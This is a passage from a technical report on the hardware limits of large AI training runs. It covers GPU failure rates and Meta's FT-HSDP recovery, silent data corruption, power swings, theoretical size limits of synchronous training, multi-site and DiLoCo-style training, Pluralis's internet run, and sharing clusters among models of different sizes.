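| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
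| Solid-state drives | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 2.9% |

Faulty computation had once been the leading cause of interruptions, but Meta reduced it by fixing specific faults and quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 405B. Effective training time was between 95% and 97%, so restarting the whole job after every failure was still practical.

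Salpekar and colleagues expect a training job on 100,000 GPUs to fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. That figure is too high in one respect, because it doesn't count the time spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint. Recovery slows down as the job grows. Setting up the connections for collective operations took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

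The figure of 18 minutes is harder to explain. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, it would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. The paper calls the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, and does not explain why the rate per server should be almost three times as high as at 32,000 GPUs. The less reliable of Meta's two research clusters had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, which would mean one every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, but neither paper gives this as the source of the figure.

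### Replicas that fail alone

Meta's remedy, called FT-HSDP, treats each data-parallel replica as a unit that can fail without stopping the others. It works as follows:

1. When a GPU fails, the other replicas wait up to 60 seconds for the missing gradient and then treat the replica as lost.
2. In each surviving replica, the GPUs check whether all of them received the complete gradient sum. If they did, they apply the update. Otherwise they discard the gradients and repeat the step.
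3. The surviving replicas go on training while the failed one gets a replacement server and restarts.
4. Suppose the failed replica is ready to return during step 100. It copies the model as it stood after step 99 from the healthy replicas, which are computing their gradients for step 100 and won't change their parameters until the end of the step.
5. At the end of step 100, the returning replica contributes a gradient made up entirely of zeros. This adds nothing to the sum, but the replica receives the same total as the others, makes the same update and begins step 101 with identical parameters.

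The returning replica also resumes its own data where it left off, so the run doesn't skip any text. Standard communication software can't easily add and remove members during a run, so Meta wrote its own all-reduce for exchanging gradients between replicas. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise. With many small replicas, each failure removes less computing power, but every replica has to store a full copy of the training state.

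#### How much time the remedy saves

Meta tested the method once at full scale, on 98,000 H100s divided into 12 replicas. Each GPU ran at about 450 trillion FLOP/s, the same speed as without the failure protection. The paper's calculation assumes that each failure stops all the replicas for 3 minutes, after which 11 of the 12 continue for 7 minutes and all 12 for the remaining 8:

effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%.

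(The printed formula has 11/18 where 11/12 belongs, but the stated result of 80% is correct.)

The stalls in the test were longer than this. Training stopped for about three minutes when the engineers shut down a replica and for roughly another 100 seconds when it returned. The team traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a software bug and a system for smoothing power use. Without those 90 seconds, the two stalls would total close to three minutes, but the team had not yet repeated the test with its fixes. With the measured stalls, effective training time is just over 70%.

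The benefit also depends on which failure rate is right. The next table applies the same calculation to three of Meta's published rates, with a 10-minute full restart and a 3-minute stall under FT-HSDP.

| Source of the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs | Effective time, full restart | Effective time, FT-HSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 50 min | 80% | 93% |
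| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 | 30 min | 67% | 88% |
| Less reliable research cluster | 6.5 | 18 min | 44% | 80% |

At the failure rate Meta observed with 32,000 GPUs, restarting the whole job would already achieve 80%. Fully synchronous recovery would therefore be inefficient but workable, though FT-HSDP would still be worth having.

#### Whether the model suffers

While a replica is missing, each step trains on less text. Meta tested the effect on 256 H100s, using mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest setting, Meta removed three replicas for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more than in an undisturbed run, but the final loss and the scores on four separate sets of test texts were indistinguishable from that run's. Scaling the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas smoothed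 out the fluctuations.

The researchers acknowledge that results from 256 GPUs may not carry over to 100,000. It is somewhat reassuring that losing one replica in 12 shrinks the batch by only 8%, since much larger changes in batch size usually have little effect on the loss.

### Other ways to survive failures

Google has used a similar approach in production. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the model's training several times an hour. After a local failure, the system continued with fewer groups of TPUs, losing tens of seconds instead of the 10 minutes or more needed to wait for healthy machines. Throughput stayed at about 97% while the failed group recovered. Over the whole run, the TPUs were computing 93.4% of the time, although about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats for debugging. These figures are stronger evidence that large synchronous jobs can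 tolerate frequent failures than Meta's single test, because they come from a complete training run.

Google's optical switches replace faulty blocks of 64 chips with spare ones. An Ironwood pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 spare blocks, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

#### SPARe

FT-HSDP trains on a smaller batch while a replica is down. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep every batch complete. The traditional method is replication, in which several groups of GPUs compute the same share of the batch, so the job can lose one group without losing any gradients. Replication with three copies takes three times the computation.

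SPARe also assigns each share to several groups, but each group works through its shares in a different order and computes only as many as the job currently needs. Before any failures, one share per group is enough. When a group fails, the software reorders the shares so that the remaining groups can cover them all with as little extra work as possible.

Even so, the first group failure doubles the computing time per step. If one of 600 groups fails, the other 599 can't cover 600 shares by computing one each, so the job moves to two shares per group. It typically stays there until about half the groups have failed. On average, the method needs two to three times the computation of a run without failures, even with 20 copies of each share.

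Lee and colleagues tested SPARe only in simulation, under harsh assumptions: 600,000 H100s, a failure every five minutes and an hour for each full restart. With SPARe, training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would have without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times with replication. With checkpoints alone, training hardly progressed.

FT-HSDP would also perform poorly in those conditions, since a three-minute stall every five minutes would by itself make training take 2.5 times as long. But much of that delay comes from slow failure detection. Meta's system waits 60 seconds before treating a replica as failed, whereas the SPARe simulation detects a failure during the next all-reduce, within seconds, and drops the failed group in a tenth of a second. At 100,000 GPUs, training briefly on a slightly smaller batch sets training back far less than doubling the computation.

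#### Recovery on the same hardware

Some failures leave the hardware usable. Kim and colleagues cite a report on 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. A memory error, for example, can end the training process on a GPU without disabling the GPU.

Leto, their system for such cases, keeps the model in memory that survives the crash and has a second process ready to take over. On clusters of 6 and 72 A100s, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with one such failure every 10 minutes, more than 95% of the time was still productive. Recovering from failures that require new hardware still takes an ordinary checkpoint or a method like Meta's.

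*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) loosens the synchronisation between replicas, and reports that training loses less time to heavy simulated failures than it does under data parallelism that only drops failed replicas.

### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip can also return a wrong result without an error message. In synchronous training, that result can enter the gradient sum and reach every replica in the same step.

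Silent corruption is rare on any one chip but regular in large jobs. *Gemini* (2023) says that Google expected it to affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption. In the 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Meta traced all of them to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to values above 10 million.

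The size of an error does not reliably predict how much harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some large errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and do lasting damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on servers with real defects to training on a healthy one. Most models fine-tuned on the defective servers performed about as well as the one from the healthy server, but in some runs the loss jumped suddenly, and in some cases these jumps ruined the model's parameters completely.

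Repeating a calculation is the most direct way to catch these errors. When training Gemini 2.5, Google's software immediately reran any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results chip by chip. It reran about 0.25% of steps and found real hardware corruption in 6% of those, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. Operators could identify a faulty chip within minutes instead of hours. The newer Ironwood TPU also has a circuit that repeats randomly chosen vector operations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle. This circuit has found defective chips that every other test had missed.

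### Power swings

Chips that train a model synchronously compute and pause together. When an H100 stops computing to communicate, its power draw can fall by 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). If 50,000 H100s drawing 700 watts each did this at once, their combined demand would drop from 35 megawatts to 7. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts in power demand when training Llama 3.

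Electricity grids must balance supply and demand at every moment, so repeated swings of this size can destabilise them. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a pattern that repeated about every 2.5 seconds in grid measurements from Dominion, a US electricity company. The pattern came from a data centre's workload, though at first it looked like a stability problem in the grid itself.

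The operators of the 100-megawatt GB200 cluster keep its GPUs busy during pauses by running meaningless calculations, which can draw up to 800 watts per GPU and are reduced when the chip is needed for real work. This removed the power swings and slowed training by less than 3%, but the extra electricity doesn't contribute to training. EasyRider instead changes the power supply of each rack, so that a sudden 80% drop in power use inside the rack reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds.

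## The size limits of a synchronous run and training across sites

Adding chips to a cluster would eventually stop making training faster, even if the chips never failed or waited for one another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the limits for three-month training runs on H100s. Beyond about 2×10^28 FLOP, utilisation falls because the chips spend too much time moving data, and beyond about 2×10^31 FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months. Llama 3 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 1/500 of the lower limit.

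Both limits arise because larger models need more text. The calculation assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters trains on ten times the tokens and takes 100 times the arithmetic. If the critical batch size stays the same, the run also has ten times as many steps, and each step has to finish in a tenth of the time. The simplest version of the calculation assumes a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in a row.

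### The shortest possible step

More chips can speed up a multiplication, but they can't start it before the previous one has finished. A step goes through 100 layers forward and 100 backward, with two multiplications in each, so it has at least 400 operations in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny multiplication on an A100. Passing the result to other chips takes a few microseconds more, so they allowed 9 microseconds for each operation. The limit follows from there:

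- shortest step = 400 × 9 µs = 3.6 milliseconds
- steps in three months = 7.9×10^6 s ÷ 3.6 ms ≈ 2.2 billion
- tokens = 2.2 billion × 4 million ≈ 8.7×10^15
- parameters = tokens ÷ 20 ≈ 4.4×10^14
- training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens ≈ 2.3×10^31 FLOP

A run at this limit would leave most of its chips idle. Keeping them busy requires filling the pipeline with microbatches, which triples the minimum step time. The run can then process only a third as many tokens, and so train only a third as many parameters, which lowers the limit to about 3×10^30 FLOP.

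### Slices too small for the network

On H100s, data movement becomes a bottleneck well before latency does. If each eight-GPU server holds a square slice of a weight matrix with side d and processes b tokens at a time, its arithmetic is proportional to d² × b, while the data it exchanges with its tensor-parallel partners is proportional to d × b. Cutting the matrix into smaller slices therefore reduces arithmetic faster than traffic. With one 50-gigabyte-per-second network card per GPU, arithmetic and communication take equally long when d is about 26,400. The server also needs to process about 590 tokens at a time, or its memory can't supply data fast enough.

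These minimum sizes determine how many servers can share a step. A pipeline with one stage per layer has 100 stages and needs about 200 microbatches to avoid idle time. With at least 590 tokens in each microbatch, a batch of 4 million tokens is enough for only 34 replicas. At the largest efficient size, the model has about 13 trillion parameters, and each layer's matrices divide into 91 slices. The run can therefore use 34 × 100 × 91 servers, or about 310,000, which contain 2.5 million H100s. At their full 16-bit speed, the H100s would complete a step every eighth of a second and perform 1.9×10^28 FLOP in three months.

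Erdil and Schneider-Joseph checked this estimate with a fuller simulation that searches for the fastest layout at each scale. They defined the limit as the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. In the table, "sparse" means mixture-of-experts models.

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3×10^27 | 2×10^27 |
| A100 | 3×10^28 | 2×10^29 |
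| H100 | 2×10^28 | 7×10^28 |
| H100, delays cut to a tenth | 1×10^29 | 7×10^28 |
| H100, NVLink speed between all chips | 4×10^29 | 7×10^29 |
| H100, both changes | 5×10^31 | 1×10^32 |

The H100 does no better than the older A100 because arithmetic speed per server roughly tripled between the two generations, while network speed only doubled. For dense models, reducing delays or raising bandwidth alone helps by a factor of 5 to 20. Doing both helps by a factor of 2,500, because fixing only one leaves the other as the bottleneck. The tenfold cut in delays is probably close to the most that technology like today's allows.

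### How firm the limits are

Both limits grow with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Doubling the useful batch size, or halving the number of layers without making the model worse, would quadruple them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore consider their closed-form estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

Their simulation assumes that the critical batch size grows with the 1/6th power of training compute. When they instead used a law from DeepSeek with an exponent of 0.33, the point at which utilisation falls rose from 2×10^28 to 3×10^33 FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. Zhang and colleagues later found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. If data and parameters grow in proportion, this implies an exponent of about a quarter, between the other two.

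Llama 3 405B also suggests that the limits are somewhat too low. It had 126 layers and a batch of 16 million tokens, so its ratio of batch size to depth was about three times the assumed one, which would raise both limits tenfold. But Meta trained it on 38 tokens per parameter instead of 20. For the same compute, a model trained on more text has fewer parameters to divide among chips and needs more steps, which would roughly halve those raised limits.

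Newer hardware has a larger effect, because the data-movement limit in the simple formula grows with the square of the number of chips in a server or rack. Treating a 72-GPU GB300 rack as one unit, as the original calculation treats an eight-GPU server, gives a limit of about 3×10^30 FLOP. Delay begins to reduce utilisation at roughly the same scale, so rack-sized scale-up domains may already have removed most of the gap between the two limits.

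Other omissions make the limits too optimistic. The simulation ignores failures and assumes that chips compute at constant speed. Devraj and colleagues measured GPUs reaching the same collective operation hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. Some of that gap would shrink along with the calculations that cause it, but an allowance of 9 microseconds leaves no time for waiting. A direct test would require millions of GPUs, so the limits remain theoretical.

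### Why power runs out first

A cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the largest current clusters, would perform about 4.7×10^27 FLOP in three months at 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip. That is about a quarter of the lower limit for H100s, 2×10^28 FLOP. Reaching that limit in three months would take 6.3 million H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 4.4 gigawatts. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 per GPU-hour used by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the run would cost about $49 billion. A run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at that price, so cost could become the limit before data movement does.

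A single site reaches practical limits long before it needs 4.4 gigawatts. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) listed construction times, permits, regulation and power supply as reasons why training at one site was reaching its limits. At the time, Google's largest training campus had a capacity of close to 300 megawatts. Li and colleagues describe the same constraints at Meta, where power, the grid and cooling determine how far apart new buildings have to be. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (November 2026), Shilov reported that power and cooling limits were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centres.

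Google responded by building campuses close together. Patel and colleagues identified three sites around Omaha, Nebraska, about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. They expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Each campus can draw on its own power supply, and light takes only about 0.4 milliseconds to travel through 50 miles of fibre.

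### Synchronous training across sites

Google has confirmed the most about training across sites. Its 2023 *Gemini* report describes synchronous training across several data centres, with data parallelism between groups of 4,096 TPUs and every other form of parallelism within a group. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Microsoft said in 2025 that its long-distance network could join Azure data centres in different regions for one training run. Patel and fellow analysts described a plan by OpenAI and Microsoft to connect very large campuses across the United States, but neither company has confirmed it.

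Meta has published the most detail. Li and colleagues report that in the multi-building network Meta has used since Llama 4, 99% of messages arrive within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings. Meta's next step is to connect regions more than 200 kilometres apart, where delays range from 100 microseconds to several milliseconds and each GPU may send at an eighth of its normal speed or less when all send at once.

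#### What distance does to a training step

To prepare for this, Meta built a test network of H100 clusters with up to 500 kilometres of coiled fibre between them. Its engineers also cut the capacity between clusters to as little as a sixteenth of what the GPUs could fill. At that lowest capacity, a 17-billion-parameter dense model, trained on a separate cluster of 64 H100s, ran 28% faster when data-parallel traffic crossed the slow links than when pipeline traffic did. A 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts ran 49% faster when pipeline traffic crossed them instead.

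Delay can slow training across sites more than low bandwidth does. In one simulation of two buildings with 4,000 GPUs each, every data-parallel group had 1,024 members and took part in 62 collective operations per step. The ring algorithm split the data into such small pieces that delay dominated communication time, and a one-millisecond delay on the link between the buildings made steps much slower.

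Summing gradients inside each site first avoids most of this. The sites then exchange only these sums, so the number of long-distance messages no longer depends on the number of replicas. Meta tested this arrangement with two groups of two replicas and found it 7% faster than ordinary sharding on the slowest links. On faster links it was slightly slower, because it needs more memory, which leaves room only for smaller microbatches.

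If two sites exchange their gradient sums only once per step, the delay is tolerable even over very long distances. Patel and colleagues put the round trip between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds, less than 1% of a six-second step. The volume of data is a bigger problem than the delay. The gradient of Llama 3 405B takes up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and each site has to send that much to the other in every step.

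Links between sites are also less reliable. Li and colleagues found that packets sent between Meta's regions were more than 20 times as likely to be lost as packets sent within a building. Large all-reduces over more than 100 kilometres needed manual tuning to reach good speeds.

#### Networks for sale in 2026

The industry now calls such networks "scale-across", to distinguish them from the scale-up and scale-out networks within a site. In *OCP Summit 2026* (October 2026), Sunkad and Baldonado presented Meta's first liquid-cooled network rack and a 102.4-terabit-per-second switch. Shilov reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on connections between regions.

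WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises WhiteFiber Continuum, a link that joins two data centres over 83 kilometres of fibre at 136 terabits per second, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light takes about 0.8 milliseconds to make that trip through the fibre, so better equipment could hardly shorten the delay. If the full capacity were available in each direction, the two sites could exchange the gradients of a 2-trillion-parameter model in about a quarter of a second. The capacity and delay are the sellers' figures for the link, not results from a training run, but they suggest that fully synchronous training between neighbouring sites depends mainly on paying for enough fibre and equipment.

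### DiLoCo: synchronising every few hundred steps

Where fast long-distance links are unavailable or too expensive, sites can exchange data less often. DiLoCo, a method from 2023 whose name stands for distributed low-communication training, lets each site train on its own for many steps between exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google paper, describes one round as follows:

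1. All the sites start with the same parameters. Each has its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains for H steps with an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW, without contacting the others. Within a site, the chips still synchronise at every step.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started the round with. The difference is called the outer gradient, because it plays the role of a gradient for the whole round.
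4. The sites average their outer gradients with an all-reduce.
5. A second, outer optimiser applies this average to the parameters from the start of the round, and every site begins the next round with the result.

Suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. The simplest outer optimiser would subtract that average and set the parameter to 0.92, the mean of the two sites' values. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds falls further than it would with plain averaging. Momentum produced much better models than plain averaging did.

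Exchanging data once every H steps reduces total traffic by a factor of H. If two sites train a model like Llama 3 405B over a link of 100 gigabits per second, each transfer of 810 gigabytes takes 65 seconds. Synchronising at every step would add that delay to each six-second step. With H = 100, the transfer happens once every ten minutes and adds about 11% to training time, and with H = 500 it adds about 2%.

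#### Spreading out the traffic

Basic DiLoCo still sends everything in one burst, so the peak demand on the link is as high as before. Streaming DiLoCo cuts the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. With 100 fragments and H = 100, the sites in the example would exchange 8.1 gigabytes at every step, which takes about 0.65 seconds. They can continue training during the transfer and apply the result a few steps late. This has little effect on quality if the delay is short.

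Streaming DiLoCo still makes a fast site wait for a slow one. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait by placing a central program, the syncer, between the groups of chips. The syncer collects a fragment as soon as a minimum number of groups have reported, or slightly later if there is time to include more groups. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens, and also to those that processed more tokens per step. A group that fails or falls behind misses that update and receives the new parameters later.

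The paper tests this idea with simulated failures. If each of 2.4 million chips fails once a year, some chip fails about every 13 seconds. In this simulation, data parallelism that continues without the failed chips spends 40% of the cluster's time on useful steps, compared with 86% for Decoupled DiLoCo with 16 groups. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes synchronisation in another way. The groups mix their parameters just enough to keep the differences small, without ever making them identical. In its experiments, training progressed about as well as with DiLoCo or slightly less well, and the chips spent less time waiting.

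#### The cost in quality

While the sites train separately, their parameters drift apart, and averaging several good sets of parameters doesn't always produce a good set. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for the reduced traffic. It also cites earlier work in which DiLoCo matched or improved on data parallelism for the same amount of compute, so the drawback doesn't always show in the results.

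*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares the two methods on a language model. The table gives perplexity on test text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Synchronisation | 2 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Every step (data parallelism) | 34.13 | 34.12 |
| Every 128 steps (DiLoCo) | 35.35 | 33.33 |
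| Every 512 steps (DiLoCo) | 36.37 | 35.99 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so synchronising every 512 steps raised the loss by 0.05 to 0.06. That is several times the 0.01 that Merrill and colleagues treated as noise in their batch-size experiments. At 128 steps the result was slightly worse with two groups but slightly better with four, which suggests that differences of this size are partly due to chance. Traffic at 512 steps was a quarter of that at 128, as expected. The reported traffic saving over data parallelism is much larger than the number of synchronisations can explain, so it is not a reliable measure of what DiLoCo saves.

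Other results are more favourable. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that DiLoCo had matched the perplexity of data parallelism with up to eight replicas, and that DiLoCo and its variants had worked for models of up to 10 billion parameters with up to 500 times less communication. It also warns that researchers had mostly compared loss and perplexity, and had rarely checked how the models performed on practical tasks after further training. Google's paper addresses this gap, reporting that models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo did about as well as conventionally trained ones on text and image tasks, for both dense and mixture-of-experts designs, and responded as well to later training.

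### Training over the internet

DiLoCo requires each site to hold the whole model. A volunteer's single home GPU usually can't, so training on such GPUs also means splitting each replica across machines connected over the internet. Pluralis Research did this between May and June 2026 with a system called Agora. Avraham and colleagues report that the run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The run used 3.1×10^22 FLOP.

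In all, 330 contributor machines took part, about 60 at a time. Most had consumer graphics cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090, and every contributor needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Pluralis ran the first and last of the model's seven pipeline stages on its own machines, which made up about 30% of the total computing power, and kept four machines in each of the other stages.

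#### How Agora reduces traffic

The activations for one 4,096-token text would normally total 671 megabits at a stage boundary and take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Agora restricts the model so that the activations leaving a stage can be reconstructed from about a hundredth as many numbers. The reconstruction is exact because the restriction is part of the model's design and applies throughout training.

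Machines that hold copies of the same stage take their own optimiser steps, as in DiLoCo, but there is no outer optimiser. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their parameters in the background, a different 5% each time, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. Training continues during the exchange, so overwriting a machine's parameters with the average would erase the progress it made in the meantime. Instead, each machine takes the difference between the average and the values it sent, and adds that to its current parameters.

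#### Results and distance from the frontier

Agora processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak computing power as a cluster of H100s training a model of similar size. Its loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a data centre. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not any harm from the compression itself. The comparison covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

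The scale is far from the frontier. At their peak 16-bit speed, all the machines together matched about 40 H100s, while Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3 405B, released in 2024. That model took about 1,200 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B and would have taken 135 years to train at Agora's pace. An internet run with ten times Agora's compute would still use less than 1% of what Meta used. Pluralis-8B is also smaller than the 10-billion-parameter models in earlier DiLoCo work.

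Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would suit their method better. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so each machine needs less bandwidth for the same amount of computing. The argument is sound for bandwidth, but memory is also a constraint. The contributors' graphics cards had a combined memory of about 3 terabytes at any one time, and storing just the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as 16-bit numbers takes 3.2 terabytes.

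A network like this also cannot admit everyone who applies. Pluralis capped the number of contributors at 60, and only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join succeeded. The last pipeline stage was the bottleneck, but the team chose not to add machines there. More copies of the stage would have drifted further apart, and the team expected the resulting slower learning to outweigh the gain in speed.

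### Whether developers still need one large cluster

A company with several large sites has a strong case for training across them instead of building one very large cluster. Google, Meta and OpenAI have already trained single models across clusters, and synchronous training works between sites far enough apart to use different power supplies. DiLoCo allows training over slower links and makes a failure at one site less disruptive. If results with thousands of chips hold for frontier runs, the power available at any one site will no longer limit the size of a run.

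The evidence is weaker that large clusters will become unnecessary. In DiLoCo, each group still has to hold a full copy of the model and train it over fast links, so a frontier model needs several large clusters instead of a single larger one. The total number of chips doesn't fall, and it rises if infrequent synchronisation makes learning less efficient. Agora trains without fast links, but only at about a thousandth of the scale a frontier model needs.

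DiLoCo doesn't directly remove the limits Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated either. It reduces traffic between replicas, but those limits come from traffic and delay within a replica, where every local step still has to pass through all the layers in order. It could help indirectly if several groups, each using a full critical batch, learned more together than one group with a larger batch would. The published comparisons use models far smaller than those at the frontier and are too limited to show whether this happens.

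Developers also have practical reasons to keep exact synchronisation while they can. According to Li and colleagues, Meta considers only methods that leave the training calculation unchanged, because other methods would make its models harder to tune and debug. In a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, a small increase in loss from an inexact method is hard to distinguish from the effect of a software fault. A fast fibre link between two sites avoids this problem by letting them stay exactly synchronised.

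## Whether the same hardware serves small and large models

Developers build very large clusters for their biggest models, but most of the models they train are far smaller. Small models can use the same chips as large ones without needing as large a cluster. The best chip for training a model may not be the best for running it.

### One chip, many model sizes

Tests of Ai2's training software help show what range of model sizes one type of chip can handle. Tao and colleagues ran the software on Nvidia B300 GPUs with mixture-of-experts models ranging from 12.9 billion parameters on 16 GPUs to 1.2 trillion on 512. A nine-step trial reached 2.38 trillion parameters. The table lists six of their eight configurations. The split column gives the number of GPUs that share a layer's experts, followed by the number of pipeline stages.

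| Total / active parameters | GPUs | Tokens per batch | Split (expert / pipeline) | Number format | Recomputed activations | Trillion FLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 billion / 1.6 billion | 16 | 8 million | 1 / 1 | 16-bit | No | 903 |
| 40.9 billion / 4.3 billion | 128 | 25 million | 8 / 1 | 16-bit | No | 841 |
| 137 billion / 7.4 billion | 128 | 25 million | 8 / 4 | 16-bit | No | 843 |
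| 296 billion / 15.1 billion | 512 | 34 million | 8 / 4 | 16-bit | No | 768 |
| 1.2 trillion / 58.4 billion | 512 | 67 million | 8 / 8 | 8-bit | Yes | 858 |
| 2.38 trillion / 58.4 billion | 512 | 67 million | 32 / 8 | 8-bit | Yes | 689 |

Memory explains most of the changes between rows. At 16 bytes per parameter, with the optimiser's data divided among 16 replicas, the smallest model's training state takes up about 61 of a B300's 288 gigabytes, so the model doesn't need to be split. Ai2 split the 1.2-trillion-parameter model into 64 parts and trained eight replicas. Calculated the same way, each GPU's share still takes up about 100 gigabytes, not counting activations.

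To fit the activations in memory, the engineers switched to 8-bit numbers and recomputed each layer's activations during the backward pass. In a separate test on four B300s, full recomputation reduced peak memory by a quarter and throughput by 21%. The faster 8-bit arithmetic probably made up for much of the lost throughput, since the 1.2-trillion-parameter model ran about as fast per GPU as the smaller ones.

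Ai2 also considered moving activations to the server's ordinary memory. A single layer would have produced activations at 384 gigabytes per second, six times what the connection to that memory can carry. Ordinary memory is therefore a poor substitute for more GPUs.

Tao and colleagues warn that these rates are not a controlled scaling curve, because the batch, layout, number format and recomputation changed along with the model. They also chose the highest rate observed for each configuration and sent tokens to experts at random, which keeps the load even. With a trained router, speed was about 1% lower for the smallest model and 9% lower for the 41-billion-parameter one. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of model size on speed, but it shows that changing the software settings and adding more of the same GPUs was enough to run models across a 93-fold range of sizes at 34–40% of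 the chip's 16-bit peak.

Some models are too small to keep a chip like the B300 busy. Suppose a layer has d inputs and d outputs per token, all 16-bit numbers. Each token needs 2d² FLOP and moves 4d bytes in and out of memory, so even with a huge batch the arithmetic intensity can't exceed d/2 FLOP per byte. A B300 performs about 280 16-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so a layer narrower than about 560 leaves its arithmetic units partly idle, unless the software keeps intermediate results on the chip. One remedy is Multi-Instance GPU, which Peake lists among the features of Nvidia's 2020 chips. It divides one GPU into as many as seven separate ones for small jobs.

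### Dividing a large cluster among small runs

A small run uses very little of a large cluster's network. Ai2's smallest model takes about 5.5 seconds per step at the measured speed. With 2-byte gradients, each GPU sends about 48 gigabytes in that time, or 9 gigabytes per second. A B300's NVLink can carry 100 times as much. The whole model also fits in each GPU's memory, so it gains nothing from a rack's pooled memory.

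Operators avoid much of this waste by running many jobs at once. A cluster of 512 GPUs could train 32 models of this size, each on its own two servers. The jobs don't synchronise, so one slow GPU delays only its own job. Small jobs also fail much less often. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a two-server job would fail about once every seven months.

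A large job is harder to schedule because it needs hundreds of well-connected servers to be free at the same time, while small jobs fit into the gaps. Flexible checkpoints help. Ai2's software records each piece of a checkpoint by its position in the full model rather than by the GPU that held it, so a run can resume on a different number of GPUs or with the model split differently across them.

The same cluster can train both small and large models well, but a developer that trains only small ones would be paying for network links it doesn't need. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a three-layer network costs about $3,100 more per GPU than a two-layer one. Separate small clusters would be cheaper for such a developer, but they can't easily be combined for a large run later because they lack fast links between them.

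#### How laboratories use their compute

Final training runs probably use less than half of a frontier developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. Some experiments are large, so most of the GPUs weren't necessarily training small models. But a developer that bought hardware only for its final runs would have needed much less than OpenAI used.

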